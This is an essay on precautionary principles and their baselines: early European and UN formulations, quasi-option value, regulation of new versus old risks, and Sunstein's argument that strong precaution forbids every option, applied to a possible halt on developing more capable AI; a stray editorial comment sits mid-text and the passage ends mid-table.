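# Why precautionary principles need a privileged baseline, and which baselines hold for an AI halt

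## What a precautionary principle says and what a baseline does

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for protective action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. Legislators first wrote such rules for air and sea pollution, and have since extended them to food, medicines, chemicals and genetically modified crops. The usual summary, "better safe than sorry", covers a family of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* divides them into rules that direct what to do, rules that set how much evidence to ask for, and rules that lay down a procedure for deciding. The long debate over whether precaution defeats itself is mostly about the rules that direct action.

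The case for acting early draws heavily on episodes in which governments acted late. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured the people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. By then, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and western Europe could expect another 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers over 35 years. The agency collected fourteen such histories, all of hazards that regulators missed. The editors also looked for cases of needless precaution but found none they thought solid enough to print. The collection is therefore good evidence that delay can kill, but a poor guide to how often early action is wasted.

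### From German air law to Wingspread

The idea took legal form in West Germany as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight". Bobbert (2025), in *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective*, finds an early version in the federal government's environmental programme of 1971, which aimed to prevent future damage through planning instead of reacting to past damage. A clean air statute followed in 1974. Forests were dying, and air pollution was one of several suspected causes. Bobbert distinguishes precaution, which starts when the danger is still only a possibility, from the older task of hazard prevention, which starts once damage is foreseeable with some definite probability, as with radiation from a nuclear plant.

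A 1985 report on the statute included proportionality in the German principle, meaning that the cost of a measure should not be out of proportion to its likely benefit. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), reports that German policy has also been described as highly interventionist and open-ended. The two accounts are compatible because a proportionality clause limits officials only as far as they can estimate the benefit, and precaution applies where those estimates are uncertain.

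International texts came next. The earliest, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), is among the strictest. Paragraph 11 tells states to avoid activities likely to do irreversible damage to nature. Activities that merely pose a significant risk need an exhaustive examination first, and their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where potential adverse effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." Read literally, the last clause would stop most large projects, because hardly anyone fully understands what a new dam or pesticide will do.

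*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015) compares two declarations adopted by the ministers of the North Sea states. In 1987 the ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they went further and committed themselves to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", though only against substances that are toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living tissue.

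The wording softened in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), the most widely quoted formulation. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for inaction but does not require any particular step. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all fully conforms to the Rio wording, provided they do not plead scientific uncertainty.

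In January 1998, 32 scholars, scientists, treaty negotiators and activists closed that loophole at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for "precautionary measures" whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some causal links remain unproved. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent and drops the words "serious", "irreversible" and "cost-effective".

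The wording grows stronger from Rio to Wingspread, but it does not strengthen steadily over the whole period. Strength is linked at least as closely to whether a text binds governments as to its date. The severe texts of 1982 and 1998 come from a General Assembly resolution and a private conference, neither of which binds a government, while the climate convention of 1992, a treaty, borrows the mild Rio formula. Both mild and severe versions survive in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 require proportionate measures, an assessment of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review as data come in. A more recent European Parliament summary, which Bobbert quotes, would simply keep a potentially harmful action on hold until further evidence arrives.

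### Three blanks to fill in

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson described a structure that these variations share, and Turner and Hartzell adopt it. Every precautionary principle has a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which sets how much evidence must connect the activity with the harm; and a remedy, which is the response required once both conditions are met.

The European Environment Agency treats London's response to cholera in 1854 as a simple case of precaution from before the term existed. The harm was cholera, which killed about 500 people in ten days in a single parish. The physician John Snow knew that nearly all of the 83 people who died near Golden Square in the first days had drawn their water from one pump, in Broad Street. This was a correlation without a known mechanism. The Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory of contaminated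 water as untenable, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884. The remedy was to remove the pump handle, which the authorities did on 8 September, the day after Snow recommended it. This probably hastened the end of an outbreak that was already declining.

Filling in any of the blanks differently gives a different principle. Officials who required a known mechanism before acting would have left the pump handle in place for thirty years, while officials who acted on any rumour of harm would have closed many of London's wells.

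Snow's case is easy in one respect. If he was wrong, he had only angered some residents, who had cleaner piped water within reach. If their only alternative had been a ditch full of sewage, removing the handle would have created a danger of the same kind as the one it averted. A danger that a precaution creates or increases is a *substitute risk*. A precaution can also take away something good, as in Turner and Hartzell's example of genetically modified crops. A ban might spare butterflies and wild salmon, but it might also deprive hungry people of food. A good that people lose because someone restricted an activity is a *forgone benefit*.

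The remedy is also vague. "Take precautions" could mean any of four things that Turner and Hartzell distinguish: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, making it smaller while the activity goes on, or repairing it afterwards. They suspect that the vagueness is hard to remove, because making a principle more precise opens it to more decisive objections.

### Weak and strong versions

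Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), describes how critics usually distinguish weak and strong versions of the principle. On a weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction in the face of a serious threat. A strong version requires restriction whenever a serious harm is plausible, whatever the restriction's downsides. Bourguignon adds a middle reading, on which uncertainty justifies action but does not require it. Bourguignon's strongest version requires regulation to stay until someone has proved the absence of hazard. The Rio text is the standard weak version. The closing clause of the World Charter comes close to a strong one. Wingspread also tends toward a strong version, although its "precautionary measures" need not mean a ban.

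Critics hold that the weak version is true but trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking care. They object that the strong version forbids the precautions it demands, a fault known as *self-defeat*. Sunstein argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

Critics who call the weak version trivial overstate their case. Turner and Hartzell read the Rio wording as an answer to people who wanted to postpone limits on greenhouse gases until all the evidence was in, so some people did hold the position it excludes. According to Steel, the weak version also rules out any decision method that scientific doubt can stall indefinitely. That is useful, but it does not tell a regulator which measure to choose, and anyone who wants an answer to a question such as "ban it or not?" needs a stronger version.

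How far to move depends on what goes in all three blanks together. Steel offers two sample principles, both about irreversible harm. The first bans an activity if it might lead to such harm, which might put a chemical company out of business. The second applies only when there is some scientific evidence of the harm, and then requires only a substitute where one is feasible, so the company could keep operating.

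### Risk, deep uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists use "risk" narrowly, for situations where people know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. An insurer pricing fire cover for ten thousand houses faces risk in this sense. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well for such risks, and European law has a separate principle of prevention for established dangers.

Under *deep uncertainty*, nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes that matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody quite knows why. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate will save it, others that it will recover unaided, and others that it will die in either case. Everyone agrees that the chemical will do some harm to land animals that drink the water. The possible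 outcomes are known, but nobody can say how likely each one is.

Complete ignorance is worse, because even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When chlorofluorocarbons came into wide use as refrigerants in the 1930s, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome. Scientists recognised the problem in the 1970s, which turned ignorance into something more like uncertainty, but by Bobbert's account governments did not act until the mid-1980s.

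Precautionary principles are meant for the second and third of these conditions, where expected costs and benefits are hard or impossible to calculate. Turner and Hartzell point out that a person who does not understand how an activity causes harm will also struggle to say which precaution would work, and that the precaution's side effects can be just as unclear. The lake example illustrates this difficulty. Hansson thinks the cautious choice is to leave the water alone, because adding the chemical could end with both a dead lake and harmed animals. A rival rule, which the economists Chisholm and Clarke defend, gives weight to forgone benefits and favours adding the chemical.

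<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: delete the stray words "Hugh-and-cry aside," so that the sentence begins "A rival rule that gives weight to forgone benefits". -->

### What a baseline does

A *baseline* is the rule that determines which risks trigger precaution. A precautionary principle needs one to recommend either adding the chemical or leaving it in the drum, because without a baseline it counts against both.

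A baseline may be arbitrary. The philosopher Per Sandin has suggested that context decides which danger counts. For example, when surgeons give antibiotics before an operation, they are taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel replies that nothing justifies leaving resistance out, since it clearly affects how doctors should prescribe. A baseline may also fail to separate the options. Requiring a minimum standard of evidence is a sensible way to exclude imaginary dangers, but the side effects of a precaution can meet the same standard, and then the principle again counts against every option.

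The most obvious baseline is the status quo, which makes whoever wants to change it responsible for the risk. The standard objection, as Munthe reports in *Precautionary Principle* (2020), is that the status quo may itself be very dangerous. Defenders of precaution have therefore looked for a baseline in the features of the risks themselves, and four candidates recur. Irreversibility limits precaution to harms that nobody can undo, an idea already present in the World Charter and at Rio. Novelty limits it to risks from new substances and technologies, rather than those people already live with. A baseline of imposed risk counts the dangers that one party creates for others without their consent. The catastrophe-only version reserves precaution for harms above a very high threshold, such as human extinction, although Manson objected that precautions might conceivably cause catastrophes too.

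These candidates often conflict. An old smelter that poisons its neighbours imposes a risk that isn't new. A chemist who tries a new compound on herself takes a new risk but imposes it on no one else.

### What an AI halt would stop

Munthe lists artificial intelligence among the fields to which ethicists have applied the precautionary principle, and a halt is the most drastic precaution available in that field. An *AI halt* is a stop, for a fixed or open-ended time, to the development of AI systems more capable than existing ones, including both training and preparatory work. People could still use existing systems to write software, get medical advice and commit fraud, so a halt would leave the harms of those systems largely unchanged. It would also leave in place every danger unrelated to AI, including diseases that a more capable system might have helped to cure.

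A halt is what Turner and Hartzell call abstinence. For people who favour a halt, the damage condition is typically a loss of human control over AI or the extinction of humanity. The knowledge condition has to be modest, because nobody has reliable probabilities for either outcome. But the cures lost to a halt are a forgone benefit, and the halt would also create a substitute risk if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on.

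Whether precaution favours a halt therefore depends on which of these dangers count. Perhaps a precautionary principle can compare the options without a baseline. If it cannot, its defenders need a baseline that counts the dangers of building more capable AI and discounts those of stopping, and a reason for choosing it that would persuade someone who did not already want the halt.

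## 1974 to 1996: keeping options open and stricter rules for new risks

Two of the four candidate baselines, irreversibility and novelty, are older than the objection that precaution defeats itself, and nobody devised either to rescue a precautionary principle. Economists arrived at irreversibility while correcting a mistake in cost-benefit analysis. Novelty was already a routine basis for stricter rules in American regulation when critics objected to it. Readers can therefore judge both baselines largely independently of their view of precaution.

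### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how a government should decide on a project that nobody can undo. Claude Henry asked the same question that year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he proved that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

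An example shows where the mistake comes from. A planner can develop a valley or preserve it. Development is irreversible and yields 10 in each of two periods. Preservation yields 4 in the first period. In the second, it yields 24 if the valley's plants have medical uses and 0 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A planner who preserves the valley in the first period can still develop it in the second and get 10.

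Suppose the planner learns nothing between the first choice and the second. Preserving in the second period has an average payoff of 12, which beats the 10 from developing, so a planner who has preserved once will do so again, for a total of 4 + 12 = 16. Developing at once yields 20 and looks clearly better.

Now suppose botanists will finish a survey of the plants before the second choice. The planner will then keep the valley and get 24 if the plants are valuable, or develop it and get 10 if they are worthless. The average is 17, so preserving first is now worth 4 + 17 = 21, which is 1 more than immediate development.

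| First choice | Before the second choice | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | Nothing left to choose | 20 |
| Preserve | Planner learns nothing | 16 |
| Preserve | Planner learns what the plants are worth | 21 |

The gap between 21 and 16 is the *quasi-option value* of preserving the valley, here 5. The term means the extra worth of a reversible choice when the chooser will learn more before having to make the irreversible one. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If P is the second-period benefit of preserving, D that of developing, and E an average over the ways things may turn out, then

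quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

For the valley this is 17 − 12 = 5. It can never be negative, because someone who picks the better option in each case does at least as well on average as someone who has to pick once for all cases. It does not depend on risk aversion, since the planner in the example values an even chance of 24 or nothing at exactly 12.

An analyst who uses only averages can still reach the right decision by subtracting the value of the option that development destroys from the value of developing. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this deduction a shadow tax. Here it lowers the value of developing from 20 to 15, just below the 16 that preservation is worth without learning.

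A tax does not rule out development, though, and Arrow and Fisher said explicitly that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". If development paid 11 a period instead of 10, developing at once would yield 22, while preserving first would yield only 21.5, even with the survey. The quasi-option value would rise to 5.5, but without learning, development would lead by 6.

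The label has caused some confusion because it might refer to either of two numbers. In the original example, learning is worth 5 to a planner who has already decided to wait, but waiting beats immediate development by only 1. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied the timing of business investments, defined their option value in a way that gives the second number. Fisher argued that the two concepts were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, builds on a correction that two other economists published in 2005 and shows that they differ. A handbook chapter, the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, uses the older name for a definition that would give 1 for the valley. The choice of definition matters when somebody has to pay for the survey. If the botanists charge 2, the survey costs less than the 5 it is worth to a planner who waits, but the planner should still develop at once,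 because waiting would yield 21 − 2 = 19 and immediate development yields 20.

### When waiting is worth nothing

The argument for waiting depends most on somebody learning something in the meantime. Without the survey, the valley has no quasi-option value, and a moratorium during which nobody does any research has none either.

Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish learning that happens without a project from learning that only the project can supply. An oil company that wants to know whether there is enough oil under the sea off California has to drill exploratory wells. They concede that the case for some development gets stronger when development is the only source of information. They thought this was unusual for environmental costs, since a biologist can study a valley's plants without anyone building on them. When some development is necessary, the right amount depends on how soon further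 development stops yielding new information. If clearing one small plot would reveal as much as clearing the whole valley, the planner should clear only the plot.

The valley example is also more lopsided than real decisions often are, because development closes off preservation but preservation leaves development open. Suppose instead that the developer will go elsewhere for good if the planner refuses today. Preserving is then worth 16 with or without the survey, because the planner can no longer act on bad news about the plants, and developing for 20 is the better choice. The OECD chapter discusses a real case of this kind. People who wanted to postpone measures against global warming pointed out that climate science was advancing quickly and that nobody could recover money spent on emission controls. But warming continues during the delay, and it may be irreversible too. When both options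 carry irreversible losses, the argument for flexibility favours neither until someone has compared those losses.

That comparison requires probabilities. With the payoffs above, preserving first is the better choice only if the chance that the plants are valuable exceeds three in seven, or about 43 percent. At 40 percent, the expected payoff from developing is higher by 0.4. A planner under deep uncertainty cannot reliably tell whether the chance is above or below that threshold. The OECD chapter suggests that waiting may help here as well, because it can reveal the probabilities. This is a fair point when little is lost by waiting, but a planner who doesn't know the odds may not know how much would be lost either.

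There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest than certainty would have. The effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value what the forests do for people in other countries. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggested a larger effect. The researchers estimated that people would want compensation worth more than 75 percent of their average total willingness to pay for committing to a clean-up immediately instead of taking another year to learn about its value. The survey had only 158 respondents, and its questions were hypothetical.

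Irreversibility as Arrow, Fisher and Henry understood it is a modest baseline. It adds a cost to the irreversible option and leaves every other risk unchanged, so it can't forbid all the options at once. But because it is part of the cost-benefit analysis, it can't trigger action before that analysis is done. Fisher and Hanemann insist that a correctly structured analysis already includes quasi-option value, and that analysts shouldn't add it again as a separate benefit. A rule that tells officials to act before they can estimate the costs and benefits needs a further argument, which Sunstein later tried to supply with a precautionary principle for irreversible harm.

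### Gatekeepers for new risks

While economists were refining the case for irreversibility, American lawmakers were regulating new risks more strictly than old ones. Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer then clerking at the US Supreme Court, described this pattern in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983). He noticed that federal agencies controlled risks by two very different procedures, screening and standard-setting. Under screening, a company that wanted to sell a new food additive or run a new nuclear plant first had to ask for permission and show that the additive or plant was acceptably safe. Under standard-setting, businesses carried on as before until an agency had gathered enough evidence to make them change. Congress generally used screening for new risks and standards for old ones. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, was supposed to screen major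 new chemicals but only set standards for those already in use.

Regulators faced more obstacles in setting workplace standards than in refusing licences for new food additives. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had wanted employers to keep out any chemical that caused cancer in animals unless they could prove that some level of exposure was safe. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency first had to demonstrate a significant risk. A year later the Court upheld the agency's limit on cotton dust, although the agency estimated that 15 percent of textile workers would still suffer from byssinosis, a lung disease. A stricter limit would have cost the industry too much. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, could refuse a licence for a new food additive simply because the manufacturer had not proved it safe.

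Screening also keeps out some products that no official rejects. If the tests for a new pesticide cost $20 million and the manufacturer expects to earn $19 million from it, the manufacturer won't apply, however safe the pesticide is. Delays in licensing also use up a company's patent term, whereas delays in setting a new standard save money for the companies that would have to meet it.

Huber's main complaint was that stricter rules for new risks could make life more dangerous. Most new products replace old ones, so keeping out a new product usually means that people keep using the old one. The Food and Drug Administration banned a type of plastic bottle because small amounts of a carcinogen leached into the drink. Yet before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass ones had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the agency had no legal authority to compare the two dangers. The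 United States banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada did the reverse, so one of the two countries had presumably kept the worse product. Separate agencies regulated nuclear and coal power plants, and strict rules for the safer technology, which Huber declined to name, could push production towards the more dangerous one.

In all these cases, the precaution leaves the old hazard in place as a substitute risk. Huber thought legislators overlooked it because the victims were invisible. A factory owner who has to install new filters will complain to Congress, but a patient who might have benefited from an unlicensed drug usually doesn't know it exists. Huber wanted to merge agencies according to what products are for, with a single regulator for all sources of electric power. He also wanted to let regulators judge a new product against the old one it would replace.

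Later writers use the term *new-source bias* for regulating new sources of risk more strictly than old ones that may be more dangerous. Huber's article shows that this practice existed and could do harm. Its evidence on how often harm occurred is much weaker. He asserts that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace, but supports this with a handful of striking cases.

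### Cars and power plants

Economists have since measured the effect, most thoroughly for air pollution. Owners scrap an old car when repairing it would cost more than the repair would add to its value. Stricter standards make new cars more expensive, so some buyers turn to used cars. This raises the value of used cars, and owners repair vehicles that they would otherwise have scrapped. Since older cars pollute more, a stricter standard can raise total pollution for a while.

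*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) reports Howard Gruenspecht's estimates of this effect for the American emission standards of 1981. He found that the standards cut new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the new standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. After six years all three were below that baseline, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was 4.5 percent below it and hydrocarbons were 15 percent below. Taken at face value, these figures show a small, temporary perverse effect, but they come from a model of how buyers respond to prices, since nobody could observe the same years without the standards.

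Stricter rules for new products could do harm. Gruenspecht later examined a Californian plan to make manufacturers sell some zero-emission cars. He calculated that spreading the extra cost over all new cars would have kept enough old ones on the road to more than cancel the reduction in emissions.

Power plants last much longer than cars, so a temporary effect can go on for decades. The Clean Air Act required new plants to be cleaner than existing ones, on the theory that the old plants would eventually close. According to Stavins, a 1988 study found that regulation had delayed their retirement and that the delay had harmed the environment. Another, from 1993, estimated that regulation had raised the age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Stavins suggests this was because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants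 had stopped improving in the 1970s, so older plants may not have been dirtier. A third study found that scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide, cost so much to run that utilities cut back output at their new plants when demand was low and kept the old, unscrubbed ones at full capacity.

The longer record for cars makes strict rules for new sources look better than Huber would have predicted. In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues (2023) assembled half a century of emission tests and found that pollution per mile from new American vehicles had fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1960s. Exhaust standards accounted for between half and all of that decline, and the benefits of the standards phased in from 2004 were 10 to 15 times the costs. The study also confirms the weakness that Huber and Gruenspecht identified. Most of the pollution in a given year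 comes from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old, which the standards barely affect, and states make the problem worse by charging higher registration fees for newer, cleaner cars. Fees that reflected each vehicle's pollution would bring gains of around $300 billion, mostly by getting old cars scrapped.

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimate that 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings from fuel economy standards, which work through the same market, disappear because people keep old cars longer. The loss is large enough to matter in designing a standard, but most of the savings remain.

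Strict rules for new sources can thus protect people even when old sources are regulated leniently, though usually less than the text of the rules suggests. The danger is greatest where equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. There, an official who counts only the risks of new plants ignores a substitute risk that is large and easy to measure. Stavins's preferred remedy is a cap on total emissions with tradable allowances, which charges old and new plants alike.

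### Whether new means safer

In 1985 Huber extended his argument to what he called public risks, which come from mass-produced or centralised technologies that individuals can neither control nor fully understand. He argued that these technologies were generally safer than the ones they replaced, and that courts, swayed by popular fears, treated them too harshly. He thought judges should leave more decisions about these risks to expert agencies.

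The law professors Clayton Gillette and James Krier take up this second version in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (1990). They grant much of it at the outset, accepting that avoiding risk has drawbacks of its own and that a world with vaccines and nuclear power might be safer than one without them. But they point out that Huber's ranking holds only if risk is measured by expected deaths and illness, and whether that is the right measure was part of the dispute. Who bears a risk also matters, partly for reasons of justice. They also model how courts and agencies behave, and conclude that critics of the courts may underestimate how well courts manage risk and overestimate how well agencies do. In their view, reformers who wanted to hand sweeping powers to experts had "utterly failed to carry a reasonable burden of proof".

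This is a strong reply to Huber's proposal about institutions but a weaker one to his complaint about novelty. Pointing out that agencies are also fallible does not address the harm done when a regulator bans plastic bottles and glass ones go on exploding. Doubts about how to measure safety also don't show that new risks deserve stricter treatment than old ones. Gillette and Krier do not claim that existing arrangements are the best available.

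Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher who wrote about the dying lake, gave a positive reason for singling out new risks. His *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996) considers decisions in which people lack more than the probabilities. They may not know all their options or what those options could lead to. They may also be unsure how to value the outcomes or which experts to trust, a point *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* explains when it sets out the same idea.

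Building a bridge might set off an unforeseeable chain of events that ends in a war, but so might leaving it unbuilt. If such bare possibilities counted, they would count against every option. Hansson therefore asks first whether the uncertainty is lopsided. Nobody has any reason to think that the bridge is more likely to cause a war than its absence, so the two possibilities cancel out. But releasing a new species of earthworm creates many more unknowns than leaving the soil alone.

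Hansson treats lopsidedness as necessary but not sufficient, and he adds three signs that an unknown danger deserves attention. The first is novelty, since surprises come mostly from things nobody has tried before. The second is the lack of any known limit to the effects in space or time. The third is interference with a complex system in balance, such as the atmosphere, which people may be unable to restore after a major disturbance. Like quasi-option value, the third sign concerns irreversibility, but it does not require probabilities.

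Novelty in this sense has little to do with when something was made. Some physicists worried that a more powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would swallow the Earth. Others answered that cosmic rays of equal or higher energy had always struck the planet, so the new machine would not produce a new kind of collision. By the same reasoning, a 1981 car was hardly novel, because it gave off the familiar pollutants in smaller amounts. Hansson's argument therefore does not support rules that kept older cars on the road.

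Chlorofluorocarbons are the opposite case, and a hard one for Huber. They replaced refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable, and nobody in the 1930s foresaw their effect on the ozone layer. A regulator who compared the known risks, as Huber recommended, would have approved them at once. Hansson's signs would have given that regulator reason to hesitate, because the compounds were synthetic, lasted for decades and ended up in the atmosphere. But this is easy to say in hindsight. The same signs would also have counted against other long-lived compounds that turned out to be harmless, and they can't be used to work out how many people should keep living with poisonous refrigerants while chemists look for a danger nobody has identified.

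## 1996 to 2005: the charge that precaution forbids every option

Huber had complained that strict rules for new products could leave people with more dangerous old ones. In 1996 Frank Cross, a law professor at the University of Texas, made a similar complaint about the precautionary principle. His article, *Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle*, is about precautions that backfire and may leave people less safe. For example, hot water loosens spilled oil from a beach but may kill the marine life there. Airbags save adults but can kill small children. Workers who strip asbestos out of a building may inhale the fibres.

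Whether a precaution backfires depends on the case, and often it does not. A few years later, two other American law professors made a broader objection that did not depend on how each case turned out. Jonathan Wiener made it in a 2002 chapter on precaution in a "multirisk world", where a rule that reduces one risk may create others. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, applies it to the strictest versions of the principle. If nothing may proceed until its proponents show that it will do no harm, then medicine, manufacturing and precautionary regulation itself are all forbidden.

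Cass Sunstein took this reasoning furthest. Cross had argued that the principle leads in bad directions. Sunstein found much of Cross's article convincing, but held that the principle leads "in no direction at all". He was criticizing the strong version, which in his reading applies to scientifically plausible risks even when the evidence for them is speculative.

### Nuclear power, new drugs and arsenic

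A country that bans nuclear power no longer has to fear accidents at its own reactors, but if it burns more coal instead, it takes on the substitute risks of dirtier air and more global warming. Sunstein mentions that China built reactors partly to avoid these risks. Opponents of both coal and nuclear power can point to solar and wind power, which Sunstein thought faced problems of cost and feasibility. Solar panels have become far cheaper since he wrote, so the substitute risks of a nuclear ban depend on when and where a country adopts it.

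In drug approval, by contrast, the harm from precaution is a forgone benefit. An agency that demands long trials protects patients from dangerous medicines, but patients whom a good medicine would have helped must go without it, and some may die. The agency has not created a new danger, since these patients were already ill. Critics of the American system call the delay the "drug lag". Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, asks whether it is "precautionary" to require extensive testing "or to do the opposite", and makes the same point about genetically modified crops.

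Defenders of precaution can answer the drug case by saying that a precautionary principle is about preventing harm and that failing to provide a benefit is a lesser fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by the philosopher Stephen John, who holds that a government's duty not to harm its population overrides its weaker duty to do good. But this does not answer the objection to a nuclear ban, because coal smoke is plainly a harm.

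In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. According to Sunstein, the stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, worried about a substitute risk. She said the cost of removing arsenic had forced water companies to close in some places with high natural levels, and their customers had dug wells and were drinking even worse water.

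The cost of the rule might itself cause deaths, because it could make people poorer, and richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million spent. At those rates, a rule costing $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. The stricter arsenic limit would save 5 people and kill 29 under the most pessimistic figures, and save 112 and kill 4 under the most optimistic. Researchers dispute whether the effect exists, and Sunstein claims only that reasonable people believe in it. That may be enough for his argument, because the strong version of the principle requires so little evidence.

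Some effects can be described as either substitute risks or forgone benefits. Ground-level ozone damages people's health, possibly even at low concentrations, but evidence also suggests that it reduces the risk of skin cancer and cataracts. Cutting ozone pollution could be described as removing a protection or as increasing a cancer risk. Which description seems natural depends on whether one starts from air with ozone or air without it. So a defender who wants to count substitute risks and ignore forgone benefits must first choose a starting point.

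A precaution may also harm people who live far from those it protects. Sunstein describes strict European limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen found in some imported foods. The limits were expected to prevent one death a year in the European Union, where about 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would reduce African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64 percent. Sunstein cites this case in reply to people who defend precaution as a way of protecting the poor. He accepts that precaution sometimes does protect them, and thinks poor countries might gain most from action on climate change.

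### The empty set

The argument behind these cases is short enough to write down. Let H(a) be the set of plausible serious harms that option *a* might cause, including harms that follow from a ban or from doing nothing. The strong version, applied to every option alike, permits *a* only if that set is empty:

permitted options = {a : H(a) = ∅}.

If every available option might cause at least one serious harm, the precautionary principle permits none of them. This problem, paralysis, goes further than self-defeat, in which the principle rules out only the precaution it demands. Sunstein makes both charges in *Precautions & nature* (2008), writing that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates" and forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between".

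Once harms are serious and plausible enough to count, their size and likelihood make no difference to the result. The formula forbids a vaccine that would save a thousand people and might kill ten, and it also forbids withholding that vaccine.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A defender could, for example, deny that the principle applies to regulation, arguing that the Wingspread statement is about "an activity" and that building a reactor is an activity while banning one is not. This would avoid paralysis, but only because the defender has decided in advance that the harms of a ban don't count. That decision is a baseline and needs a justification.

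One could also deny that every option carries a plausible serious harm. Removing the Broad Street pump handle carried none, because residents had cleaner water within reach, so the strong version would have required the removal without also forbidding it. Sunstein calls forgone benefits and substitute risks "the rule, not the exception", which leaves room for exceptions. He also accepts "prudent avoidance", meaning modest, inexpensive steps against uncertain dangers. The argument that spending causes deaths extends his premise to expensive regulations but is weak against cheap ones.

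The list of options can also grow. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, recommends looking for "risk-superior moves" as well as weighing one risk against another. A technology that avoided both reactor accidents and coal smoke would be an example, if it had no serious dangers of its own.

Sunstein's argument therefore shows only that the strong version gives no guidance when every available option could plausibly cause serious harm. That is still a serious defect, because the precautions people argue about for years are seldom cheap and harmless.

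A baseline can repair the defect by working as a filter. If B is the set of harms that count, the rule becomes

permitted options = {a : H(a) ∩ B = ∅},

which means that an option is permitted if none of its plausible serious harms belongs to B. A filter that lets in too many harms still forbids everything. One that lets in too few permits everything, which is no more helpful to someone who has to choose. The filter gives guidance only if it catches some of the options and spares others.

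Governments already choose which risks to worry about. Wiener finds that Europe has been stricter than the United States about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about particulate air pollution and mad cow disease in donated blood. He rejects the common view that Europeans are simply more cautious. Sunstein goes further, arguing that no society can logically be highly precautionary about all risks. Wiener's comparison supports the claim that governments are selective, but it doesn't show that they follow a consistent rule. Farmers who want protection from foreign competitors may influence these choices as much as any theory of precaution does.

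### What different filters do to a nuclear ban

Defenders propose two groups of baselines. Some filter harms by kind, such as whether the harm would be irreversible or catastrophic, and others by source, such as whether it would come from a new technology or somebody else's decision. The difference is easiest to see in a simplified choice between keeping reactors and banning them, where a ban would lead to more coal burning.

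| Baseline | What counts against keeping reactors | What counts against a ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accidents and radioactive waste | Air pollution and warming | Both forbidden |
| Irreversible harm | Long-lived waste and contaminated land | Lasting changes to the climate | Both forbidden, unless the harm on one side can be undone |
| Catastrophic harm | An accident, if it could be large enough | Warming, if the extra coal could make it severe enough | Depends on the facts and the threshold |
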